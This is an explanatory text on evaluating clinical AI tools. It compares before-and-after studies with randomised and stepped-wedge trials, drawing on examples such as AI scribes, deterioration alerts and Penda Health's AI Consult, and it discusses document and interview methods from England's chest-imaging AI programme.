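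Regression discontinuity becomes harder to use when a hospital keeps updating the model or its threshold. A patient with a 12% risk might trigger an alert in January, when the threshold is 10%, but not in June, when it is 15%. If the model changes too, the same patient might score 12% under one version and 16% under the next. Earlier patients' results can also influence the updates, and so affect which later patients trigger the alert. An ordinary analysis assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another's in this way.

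In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose calculating the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold. The analyst can then compare patients who would have had similar scores under every version but received different care because they arrived at different times.

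Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method only on simulated patients, where they knew the true effect. When only the threshold changed, the method estimated that referring patients to a prevention programme raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. When the model was recalibrated, an estimate of the effect on heart attacks and strokes was less accurate, at 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0. They advise hospitals to wait before making the first update, keep changes small and limit how often they make them. A hospital using the method also needs to keep the old versions of its model to recalculate the scores.

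## Randomised trials as a check on before-and-after results

If researchers draw lots to decide which wards get an AI system, the wards' own characteristics cannot influence the choice. With enough wards, the invented hospital's falling death rate, sicker patients and extra nurses would affect the two groups about equally, so subtracting one group's death rate from the other's would remove their effects. It would also remove regression to the mean, because a ward that had just had an unlucky year would be equally likely to be in either group.

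Even in a randomised trial, an AI system can change how staff record the outcome. If a sepsis alert leads staff to diagnose milder cases, this happens only in the group with the alert, so death rates among recorded sepsis patients are not comparable between the groups.

Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. If they randomise patients, a nurse may care for people in both groups and use what she learned from warnings about one group when treating the other. This spillover, which also worried the *C. difficile* researchers, usually makes the estimated effect smaller. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces it, but there are fewer of them to randomise, so the groups are more likely to differ by chance.

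### Low use and intention-to-treat analysis

An intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by the group they were assigned to, whether or not staff used the system for them. Suppose the invented hospital randomly assigns the alert to wards with 10,000 patients, while wards with another 10,000 do without it. Without the alert, 300 patients in each group would die. Nurses use the alert for half of their patients and it prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 of those, so 290 die in the alert group. The death rate is therefore 2.9% with the alert and 3.0% without it, or 1 fewer death per 1,000 patients. This difference is the effect of giving wards the alert when nurses ignore it for half of their patients.

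Counting only the 5,000 patients whose nurses used the alert, as the managers might prefer, could bias the comparison, because nurses chose those patients and only the wards were balanced by lot. Suppose nurses used the alert mainly for people who already looked ill, 200 of whom would have died without it. With the alert, 190 die, or 3.8%, compared with 3.0% in the control group. The alert then appears to increase deaths, although it prevented ten. If nurses had used it mainly for healthier patients, it would have looked far better than it was.

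There is a safer way to estimate the effect on patients whose nurses used the alert:

effect on patients reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share of patients reached

In the example, this gives −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2 deaths per 1,000, which is correct. The same division gave a wrong answer in the before-and-after comparison because it also doubled unrelated changes in the death rate. In a trial, the comparison with the control group has already removed those changes. The analyst still has to assume that the alert did nothing for patients whose nurses ignored it.

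Low use also means a trial needs many more patients. If nurses used the alert for every patient, the hospital would need about 110,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they used it for only half, the hospital would need about 450,000 in each group.

In the TRICORDER trial, researchers in north-west London randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive an AI stethoscope, which checks heart sounds and electrical signals for signs of heart disease, and 109 to continue as usual. Practices assigned the device did not diagnose significantly more heart failure than the others. But patients whom doctors examined with it were about 2.3 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients in the comparison practices. Doctors had most reason to use the stethoscope when they already suspected heart disease, so this difference partly reflects whom they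 chose to examine. After a year, about 70% of the practices given the device had stopped using it or rarely used it. The trial gives little support for handing out the stethoscopes, but it does not rule out a benefit in practices that use them regularly.

### The stepped-wedge trial

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site or clinician starts without the system, and researchers draw lots for the order in which they receive it. A 24-week trial with three groups might run like this:

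| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Without AI | With AI | With AI | With AI |
| Group 2 | Without AI | Without AI | With AI | With AI |
| Group 3 | Without AI | Without AI | Without AI | With AI |

This is a staggered rollout in which the best-run wards cannot volunteer to go first. The weeks with AI fall later in the trial on average, so comparing them with the weeks without it would again mix the AI's effect with the background trend. Analysts therefore adjust for the calendar period. In the last six weeks every ward has the AI, so those weeks can help estimate its effect only if the analyst relies on a statistical model to link them to earlier ones.

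### Time savings from AI scribes

AI scribes are the best case for comparing the two designs, because researchers have studied them with both before-and-after studies and randomised trials, and health record software measures how long clinicians spend on notes. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), Duggan, Gervase and colleagues report a before-and-after study without a control group at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave the scribe DAX Copilot to 46 clinicians who had expressed interest or been nominated by their department heads, and compared five weeks of use with the previous nine months.

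In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to DAX, Nabla (a rival scribe) or no scribe for two months. Afshar and Baumann's slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), present a 24-week stepped-wedge trial of a scribe from the company Abridge, run at the University of Wisconsin with 66 practitioners in three groups.

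| Study | Scribe | Change in time on notes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, before-and-after | DAX | −1.6 minutes per appointment (−2.3 to −0.8), or about −15% |
| UCLA, randomised | DAX | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
| UCLA, randomised | Nabla | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Wisconsin, stepped-wedge | Abridge | −0.36 hours a day (−0.55 to −0.17) |

The Pennsylvania figure is adjusted for differences such as workload and the complexity of patients' problems. Without that adjustment, time on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes, or 20%.

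UCLA's control group shows how a before-and-after study can overstate the time saved by an AI scribe. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians using the Nabla scribe cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians with no scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds. If UCLA had given Nabla to everyone and compared note times before and after, it would have reported a 15% reduction, over two-fifths of which would have happened anyway.

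A similar pattern appeared in a much larger, non-randomised study of 3,442 physicians, described in the review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*. Time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for non-users. Subtracting the non-users' change reduces the users' saving from 30 seconds to about 12 seconds.

Study design is probably not the only reason for the gap between the two DAX results. Physicians at UCLA used DAX in only 33.5% of visits, and the trial counted all their notes, whereas Duggan and colleagues' main analysis left out weeks in which a clinician did not use the scribe at all. The Pennsylvania clinicians also started from more than twice as many minutes per appointment as the UCLA physicians spent per note, so they may have had more time to save. Enthusiasm alone is a less convincing explanation,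 because UCLA also recruited physicians through emails and referrals from department leaders before randomising them, according to an earlier account of the trial, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*.

Dividing the overall saving by the share of visits in which physicians used the tool gives a rough idea of how much low use matters. For DAX at UCLA, a saving of 1.7% across all notes becomes about 5% in the visits where physicians used it, with an interval from a 28% saving to an 18% increase. The trial found no clear benefit from offering DAX to physicians, who used it for a third of their visits, but it did not disprove the Pennsylvania estimate of 15%, which lies well inside that interval. The same calculation for Nabla gives a saving of about 32% in the visits where it was used, though this estimate is also very uncertain.

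Use was also low in a smaller randomised trial of DAX. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), 12 of the 25 clinicians assigned the scribe used it in fewer than 45% of visits. The researchers analysed the seven heaviest users separately and found that they saved 1.4 minutes per visit on problem-focused appointments, but chance could easily explain that saving (p = 0.38). Selecting heavy users also meant the comparison was no longer randomised, because the clinicians who liked the scribe may have differed from the rest.

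In the before-and-after study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers watched consultations and timed the work. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation with a scribe, although consultations as a whole were no shorter. Direct observation captures work that software logs miss, but it still cannot show how much faster the doctors would have become without the scribe.

In Wisconsin, the saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day barely changed when the researchers removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations. The estimate for work outside normal hours was less stable, which shows that a few strange entries in the record system's logs can affect even a randomised result. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives a fall of 0.50 hours a day (interval 0.09 to 0.90), but Afshar and Baumann report only 0.19 hours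 (interval 0.00 to 0.38) without the top 3% of observations.

The Wisconsin practitioners also rated their exhaustion and detachment from work 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale while they had the scribe (interval 0.25 to 0.62). They knew when they had it, and people may report feeling better because they hope a tool will help. Such hopes are less likely to affect the time logs than the questionnaires.

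A good unrandomised control group may produce a result close to a trial's. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports a fall of about 10% in documentation time relative to clinicians without a scribe, similar to UCLA's result for Nabla. But the match may be a coincidence, because products differ. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues compared two scribes in a randomised crossover trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (2026), and found that one saved more time than the other. Together, the trials make a modest average saving more believable than the 20% fall in Pennsylvania's unadjusted figures.

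### Trials of alerts for deteriorating patients

The evidence on alerts does not follow the same pattern, since the largest fall in deaths came from a randomised trial. The trial tested CONCERN, a warning system that uses the timing and frequency of nurses' record-keeping, because nurses tend to check and write more about patients who worry them. Researchers randomly assigned hospital units to show staff the warnings or continue with usual care, and the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays at two US health systems. Amusa and colleagues report that the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (interval 22% to 47%) and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter.

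Amusa and colleagues warn that other improvement programmes may have been running at the same time. A hospital-wide programme would have reached both groups of units, so it could not easily explain the difference, but one confined to a few units could have affected the groups unequally. The effect is also very large for a system that only warns staff. Patients in the CONCERN group moved to intensive care more often, which is consistent with staff acting sooner, but another trial would be valuable before hospitals expect deaths to fall by a third.

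A 2024 stepped-wedge trial, also in Amusa and colleagues' review, found no change in deaths, intensive-care admissions or length of stay after hospitals introduced a digital early-warning score. A before-and-after study of the simple score at Duke University, where nurses mostly ignored its warnings, also found no clear benefit. Among 85,322 patients, the risk of death or transfer to intensive care after Duke introduced the score was 0.94 times the earlier risk at its academic hospital (interval 0.84 to 1.05) and 0.90 times at its community hospital (interval 0.77 to 1.05).

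Studies of each design have therefore found both large benefits and null results, if COMPOSER's 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths counts as large. These results cannot show how much the design matters, because differences in the tools, the patients and the staff's response could easily outweigh the difference between designs. COMPOSER warned emergency nurses about sepsis, CONCERN covered inpatients with many illnesses, and the Duke score used a simple formula.

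### AI Consult in Kenya

Two studies of the same tool, AI Consult, in the same clinics allow a closer comparison of outcomes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built the tool into its record system. As a clinician fills in the notes, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checks them and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but doesn't have to change the decision.

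For the first study, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 20,589 visits handled by 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 18,990 visits handled by 49 clinicians who did not. (These add up to 39,579 visits, slightly fewer than the 39,849 in the paper's summary.) Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors.

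The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates below are approximate and were calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
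| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The raters saw only the written record. By the end of the study, a typical note in the AI group had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked about a symptom but did not write down the answer could seem to have made an error, and AI Consult prompted people to write more. Some of the measured improvement in history-taking may therefore come from fuller notes. The treatment result is harder to explain this way, because the record lists the medicines the clinician prescribed.

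Penda also measured how often a visit ended with a red warning still unresolved. It could compare both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians who could not see its warnings. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in each group, so seeing the warnings made little difference. Penda then made the software faster and began what it called active deployment, in which colleagues promoted the tool, managers coached clinicians who ignored it, and clinicians saw how their rates ranked against their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

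A general improvement at Penda is an unlikely explanation, because the rate in the other group was stable. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from coaching, faster software or simple practice. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction) and 12.7% afterwards. The published intervals suggest that chance could still explain the difference between the periods (p of about 0.07).

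In this case, a before-and-after comparison of red warnings in the AI group would have given almost the same answer as the randomised one, because the control group barely changed. At UCLA, the equivalent comparison would have exaggerated the saving. An evaluator cannot know whether a before-and-after comparison is misleading without a control group or good evidence about the trend.

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group told Penda they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.234). Only about 38% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so a later trial with expert review of patients' outcomes was especially useful.

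*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran at 16 Penda facilities from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide most of the care there, to work with or without AI Consult. They did not randomise patients because an officer could not realistically forget the tool's advice between one patient and the next. The study enrolled 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

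Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the facility and the officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the tool. One likely reason is that randomisation left the two groups unevenly spread across facilities. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, treated 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Adjustment was sensible, but the result is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on that adjustment.

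The trial's findings on the quality of records are consistent with the first study's. Experts had 1.74 times the odds of judging the recorded diagnosis appropriate in the AI group (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the result for treatment plans was similar. But in the 1,000 visits with red alerts that the experts reviewed, officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The experts considered about 92% of that advice safe and appropriate.

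Spillover may have hidden part of any benefit. Officers in both groups worked side by side, and a clinician in the first study had described a "ripple effect on non users of AI". The second trial began four days after the first study ended, so any officer who moved from the first AI group into the second control group would have brought habits learned from the tool. A software error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool, but it affected only 45 visits.

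The analysis that Agweyu and colleagues label intention-to-treat was not a strict one. They left out 254 visits in which a patient saw more than one officer from the same group and 306 in which a patient saw officers from both groups. These were few compared with the 9,347 visits they analysed, but in normal care patients sometimes see more than one officer because of shift changes or second opinions.

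The 14-day follow-up was too short to detect benefits such as better blood pressure control. Although randomisation made the groups comparable, deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare usefully, with 17 patients affected in the control group and 14 in the AI group. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Why England's evaluators rarely randomised

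England's AI in Health and Care Award paid for independent evaluations of 13 products that were ready for use at several sites. NHS England reports that evaluators planned only two as randomised trials, both of which randomised whole sites. The other 11 were before-and-after studies, some with matched control sites. NHS England recommends that future programmes encourage such designs, along with interviews and other qualitative work.

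Some hospitals had already installed the technology, so they could not be randomised to start or wait. This did not rule out randomising the hospitals that were still waiting. Researchers can also sometimes randomise the times at which an installed system runs, as in the Polish colonoscopy trial, where the AI ran on some days and not on others. This would be harder with software that staff rely on in emergencies. Earlier installation is also a problem for before-and-after studies, which need records from before the software arrived.

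NHS England commissioned the evaluators after it had selected the projects, when companies had already settled their deployment plans. This sometimes ruled out randomisation. A funder could avoid the problem by bringing in evaluators before anyone chooses the sites.

Other project teams did not want a trial to delay the technology. This objection is reasonable when a trial makes half the hospitals wait until the end. It is weaker when a supplier cannot install the system everywhere at once, because some hospitals have to wait anyway and a draw can decide which. The Wisconsin team chose a stepped-wedge trial for this reason, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. A draw can still cause delay if the first hospital on the list is not ready. But NHS England advises allowing at least two years to evaluate a technology at several sites, and the UCLA, Wisconsin and Kenyan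 trials each ran for less than six months. Those trials were easier to run because each took place within a single organisation.

The evaluators also valued before-and-after designs because suppliers keep updating their software. If an update arrives mid-study, either design gives an average result across the two versions, but a trial's control group still accounts for everything else that changed. Afshar and Baumann could not control when the Wisconsin scribe was updated or what the updates changed, and they checked every two weeks for sudden changes in its performance.

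A more serious problem is that the trial's results go out of date. AI Consult ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the findings in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that moment. Before-and-after results also go out of date, but a hospital that already has the data can repeat a before-and-after study more quickly and cheaply than a trial.

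The evaluators' best practical argument is that sites may drop out or barely use the technology. One project planned to compare four hospitals that had AI for chest images with four that did not. It recruited only two sites with the AI, and their clinicians were not using its output to guide care, so no trial could have measured its effect on care there. The evaluators instead compared the AI's past output with doctors' assessments, and used the money saved to study why staff were not using it.

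Randomising eight hospitals could also have produced unbalanced groups. If two of the eight were specialist centres, a random split into two groups of four would put both in the same group 43% of the time. Researchers can prevent this by placing one in each group before drawing lots for the rest, but they cannot balance every important difference this way. With so few sites, a carefully matched comparison may be nearly as good as a trial. Randomising many clinicians, as UCLA did, is more informative when spillover is likely to be small.

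### How far the two designs differ on average

No review appears to have measured the average difference between randomised and before-and-after results for clinical AI. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports the modest UCLA result alongside before-and-after studies that mostly found savings and lacked control groups, but does not calculate the difference. Comparing the average result of each kind of study would mix the effect of study design with differences in products, staff and how often people used the tools.

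A fairer method would be to analyse the same trial twice, first comparing the AI group only with its own earlier results and then adding the control group. The two answers differ widely for Nabla at UCLA and hardly at all for red warnings at Penda. Many trials already collect the earlier data this requires, and publishing both answers would show hospitals how wrong a before-and-after comparison tends to be for each kind of tool.

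## What documents and interviews show about AI in hospitals

Morley and colleagues suggested combining documents and interviews, and researchers in England have now tried this on a large scale. The English work shows how evaluators can find out when staff began to use an AI system, who used it and what else the hospital changed.

In 2023, NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which paid £21 million to help hospitals use AI on chest X-rays and chest CT scans, partly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 imaging networks, regional groups of NHS trusts that work together on scanning. A trust is an NHS organisation that runs local services, such as one or more hospitals. The programme covered 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. The software marks suspicious areas on a scan and can move urgent scans up the list for reporting. Staff must read each scan before they look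 at the AI's result.

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networks chose the software and prepared to use it. The researchers collected 166 documents, held 51 interviews and observed 57 meetings and other activities in 10 of the 12 networks. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the same research.

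### Collecting the evidence

The researchers asked networks and trusts for their key documents. Five kinds were especially useful:

| Document | What an evaluator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software specification | What the network wanted the AI to do, and with which IT systems |
| Tender scoring summary | How the selection panel ranked the competing suppliers |
| Implementation plan | Who was supposed to do what, and by when |
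| Data protection impact assessment | Which patient data the software uses and how the trust protects them |
| Patient safety risk assessment | What staff thought could go wrong and how they meant to prevent it |

In documentary analysis, the evaluator notes who wrote each document, when, for whom and why, and separates plans from records of what happened. An implementation plan from October 2023 is good evidence of what managers intended at the time, but not of what radiologists were doing the following spring.

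Ramsay and colleagues chose interviewees by purposive sampling, which means selecting people for what they know rather than at random. They looked for one or two people in each network and three or four in each trust they studied closely, all with direct experience of buying the AI or preparing for it. The interviewees included network leads, radiologists, radiographers, IT managers, project managers and suppliers. Of the 54 people they approached, three did not reply and nobody refused.

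The interviews were semi-structured. The interviewer worked from a list of topics, which made answers from different trusts comparable, but could also follow up on unexpected answers. If a radiologist mentioned that a safety committee had delayed the project, the interviewer could ask what the committee wanted and how the team responded. A questionnaire with fixed answers might have recorded only the delay.

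The researchers also watched meetings without taking part. These were mostly meetings where managers planned and oversaw the work, along with a training session and a review of safety risks.

There is much more evidence for some networks than for others. Ramsay and colleagues studied three networks in depth, including two trusts in each. These three account for 25 of the 51 interviews and 45 of the 57 observations. One of the other seven networks contributed two interviews, one observed meeting and two documents.

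### Turning transcripts into themes

The researchers analysed the interviews twice. During the fieldwork, they summarised what they had learned about each network on a template called a rapid assessment procedure sheet, so that they could give the networks early feedback. Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2024) made the first lessons public in December 2024, when most of the 66 trusts had not started using the AI and could still act on them.

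The researchers then returned to the full transcripts and coded them line by line, attaching a short label to each relevant passage so that they could compare passages with the same label. For example, a radiographer whose trust had no project manager said that "we are literally just treading water". The researchers placed this remark under a lack of project management, which they grouped with other shortages under "resources and capacity", one of six overall factors they used to explain why progress was fast or slow.

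Another team might have grouped the same remarks differently. Four researchers led the coding, so the result depended less on one person's interpretation. They also presented their findings to the networks at national meetings and a webinar. Attendees could correct factual mistakes, but they had all been involved in the programme and might have shared its blind spots.

Ramsay and colleagues organised the themes using the NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) framework. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Beyond Adoption* to help predict and evaluate the success of technology programmes in health and social care. The descriptions of its seven domains below follow *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care*, and the examples come from the chest-imaging programme.

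| Domain | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The illness that the technology addresses | Lung cancer, which doctors often find at a late stage |
| Technology | How simple, stable and usable it is | The software has to work with each trust's imaging systems |
| Value proposition | What each group gains from it | Shorter waits for patients and less pressure on staff |
| Adopters | Whether users are willing and able to use it | Some senior doctors worried about accountability |
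| Organisation | Its fit with culture, structure and resources | Some trusts had a project manager and others did not |
| Wider system | Law, policy and economic conditions | National funding came with a tight timetable |
| Embedding and adaptation over time | Whether it becomes routine and can change | Most trusts had not used the AI for long enough to tell |

Evaluators can also rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex, as *Contextual Factors That Impact the Implementation of Patient Portals* explains. A complicated domain has many parts but is largely predictable, while the parts of a complex one affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. Connecting the software to one familiar imaging system might be complicated, but it could become complex if the trust was replacing that system at the same time.

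Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, used the NASSS framework at a Canadian hospital with 87 AI projects, only four of which had become part of its services. They chose it partly because it draws together 28 earlier frameworks. They looked for themes outside its seven domains and found none. This could mean that the framework is thorough, but domains as broad as "organisation" and "wider system" can cover almost any problem. NASSS works well as a checklist of areas evaluators might otherwise overlook, such as the law or patients, but they cannot use it to determine which problem mattered most.

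### What each source can establish

Documents are a better source than interviews for dates, promises, specifications and known risks. People forget dates, and what happened later may change how they describe an old promise. The programme expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023, but the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied in depth signed in March, May and September 2024.

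Interviews help to explain the delay, which the contract dates alone could not explain. One radiologist said the initial buying process had been quick and legal challenges from losing suppliers took longest.

Interviews can also show that a formal procedure had little influence, which may not be clear from the scoring criteria. All the networks had to consider equality when they chose a supplier, but interviewees said that doing so rarely changed the result, and some regarded it as box-ticking.

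Staff can also reveal interruptions that an official start date doesn't show. In one case, radiographers had begun to use new standard codes in their reports when radiologists objected to the wording and told them to stop. "It was just stop, start, stop, start," one radiographer said. An analyst who knew only the start date would wrongly assume that the codes were used continuously from then on.

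Observation adds details that people may not think to write down or mention. At one trust, the researchers saw the safety officer join an extended project meeting to go through the risk documents with the team, which sped up approval. Teams at other trusts had to wait for infrequent committee meetings.

### Agreement, silence and contradiction

Triangulation means checking one kind of evidence against another. Agreement between sources is most convincing when they could easily have disagreed. In seven networks, for example, the researchers found that staff had trouble supplying data on outcomes. The data supported this, since only eight of 11 networks had submitted figures for the period before the AI was introduced, and some returns lacked information on cancer diagnoses. (The fuller account counts 11 networks instead of 12, probably because one joined late.) Staff might have exaggerated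 their difficulties in an interview, but the gaps could be checked in the returns.

If a manager writes in a monthly report that training went well and then tells an interviewer the same thing, the evaluator still has only one person's opinion. Attendance records or an interview with someone who took the training would be a better check.

Gaps in the documents are harder to interpret. When Ramsay and colleagues recorded whether networks planned to tell patients about the AI, two networks had no such plans and another two had reported nothing either way. Counting all four as "no" would have doubled the number that seemed to have decided against it. A missing document is also weak evidence that something did not happen, especially when the hospital chose which documents to hand over. An omission is stronger evidence if the document would normally mention the event. For example, if a detailed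 log of IT faults covers all of March and lists no AI failure, a long failure that month is unlikely.

When two sources contradict each other, the evaluator should first check that they describe the same place and time. One radiologist in the study complained that safety approval involved many committees and did not change what staff did. However, staff reviewing a site's safety risks realised they could not stop untrained colleagues from opening the AI's results, so they decided to keep a formal training log. Both accounts can be true, because approval may have been useful at one site and a formality at another.

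Some contradictions come from differences in definition. The 2025 article dates the start of clinical use to May 2024, while the fuller account dates it to April. One date may refer to the first limited use and the other to something closer to normal service, or one may be a mistake. An evaluator who could not resolve the difference could run the analysis with each date and report whether the result changed.

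### When the "after" period began

The gap between plan and practice matters a great deal for a before-and-after comparison. The programme planned for hospitals to begin clinical use in December 2023. Staff were using the AI in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. The three networks studied in depth show how far the dates varied:

| | Contracts signed | Clinical use began |
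|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 |
| Second network | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Third network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 |

An analyst who relied on the plan might compare the year from December 2023 to November 2024 with the year before. For 66 trusts, the "after" period would contain 66 × 12 = 792 months of data, counting each trust's months separately. Even if all 24 trusts had started at the beginning of April 2024, staff would have had the AI for only 24 × 8 = 192 of those months, or 24%. If the number of trusts using the AI had risen steadily from zero to 24 over those eight months, the total would be about 96 months, or 12%.

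The AI might, for example, shorten the average wait for a scan report by two days wherever staff used it. If use rose steadily and every trust reported the same number of scans each month, the analyst would find an average reduction of only about a quarter of a day (2 × 0.12 = 0.24). In the second network, the analyst would be comparing two years in which staff did not use AI.

The wrong date could also make the AI look better than it was. Some networks had introduced standard reporting codes, reorganised their reporting services or changed other IT systems. Ramsay and colleagues found that some of these changes were already reducing backlogs and reporting times before the AI went live. If the "after" period began in December 2023, it could include those gains, and evaluators could attribute them to software that staff had not yet used.

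The remedy is to find each trust's own go-live date and check it against the software's log. The analyst also has to decide what counts as going live. Some trusts first ran the AI in "shadow mode", without using its results in patient care, and some let a few trained "super users" try it before everyone else. In a study of effects on patients, shadow mode belongs in the "before" period. The super-user period is better treated as partial use or left out of the analysis.

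One network's project manager said that a trust with a dedicated project manager was "flying ahead" of the others, so even with correct dates, trusts that are still waiting may be a poor control group for the early starters.

Hospitals may also change the software's settings after it goes live. Ramsay and colleagues expected hospitals to adjust the threshold at which the AI classifies an X-ray as abnormal, partly to control demand for follow-up CT scans. A fall in the number of abnormal results might then result from a new threshold, so the analyst needs the date of each adjustment.

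### Why the chest-imaging programme was slow

Much of the delay came from work that each trust had to do for itself. A network could choose a supplier for all its trusts but had no authority to sign contracts on their behalf. In some networks, one trust led and the others adopted its contract, while in other networks each trust made its own. Every network also received queries from losing suppliers, ranging from requests for feedback to legal challenges.

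The trusts then had to approve the software's safety and its use of patient data. They had different committees and forms, and many would not or could not accept paperwork in another trust's format. A risk assessment that one hospital had approved might therefore need rewriting for the next.

IT caused similar repetition because the AI had to exchange information with the systems that store scans and manage radiology work, and these often differed between trusts in the same network. One network had already bought a single image-storage system for all its trusts. Its lead recalled a colleague saying that AI projects were usually like skateboarding on gravel, but in this network it was like skateboarding on concrete. Another network used the programme as an opportunity to move its trusts to a common system, which delayed this AI project but may make later ones easier.

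Staff had little time for the AI project, which coincided with winter pressure on hospitals and strikes by junior doctors. Where there was no project manager, radiographers and other staff organised the project alongside their normal jobs. One radiographer had heard of an online training package but had not yet had time to look for it.

Some senior doctors also asked who would be accountable if a patient's disease was missed, but the training sessions did not address this. The official position was that a human made every decision and the AI only offered support. A doctor might still wonder how a court would view overruling a correct warning. Such doubts could affect how often staff follow the AI, and they would not appear in a count of completed training sessions.

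The programme required trusts to report figures from before and after they introduced the AI, and released funds only after they had shared the "before" figures. This was a sensible way to protect the evaluation, but one network project manager said the exercise had been "painful for every single trust". Many trusts did not have analysts for the task. Some could not link a patient's X-ray to the CT scan that followed it, and others used dictation software that did not pass reporting times to the radiology system.

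These gaps limit what any later comparison can measure. The usual systems recorded when staff took a scan and when they issued the report, but not when a radiologist started writing it. Analysts could therefore calculate the total wait but not the reading time. If the AI saved three minutes of reading, that saving could be too small to detect in a total wait of hours or days. A hospital that wants to measure reading time has to start recording it before it introduces the AI.

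### Why pilots in the NHS AI Lab did not spread

The chest-imaging programme had money to put AI into dozens of trusts, but many other products never get beyond a pilot at a few sites. In *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied the NHS AI Lab to find out why. The government set up the Lab in 2019 with an initial £250 million to support the development and use of AI in healthcare.

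The researchers reviewed 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings and workshops. The documents included business cases, minutes, monthly reports and reports on lessons learned. The researchers used these documents to trace the Lab's decisions and compare its stated aims with the results it later reported. They also examined in more detail ten AI projects that had reached real-world testing or early adoption.

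Mozaffar and colleagues coded this material and identified 15 obstacles, which they grouped into four mechanisms. One mechanism was that pilots were funded without a clear route into routine use. An adviser said that "scale has been an afterthought". A supplier could not sell its product until it had signed a commercial agreement, which it expected to take about two years. It said nobody had explained the requirements at the start.

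Another mechanism was the division of responsibility. One regulator checks that medical devices are safe, NICE judges whether they are effective and worth the cost, and trusts make many of their own purchasing decisions. Government can add further steps. One supplier said that an election and the need for ministers' approval had slowed a programme meant to speed up the use of AI.

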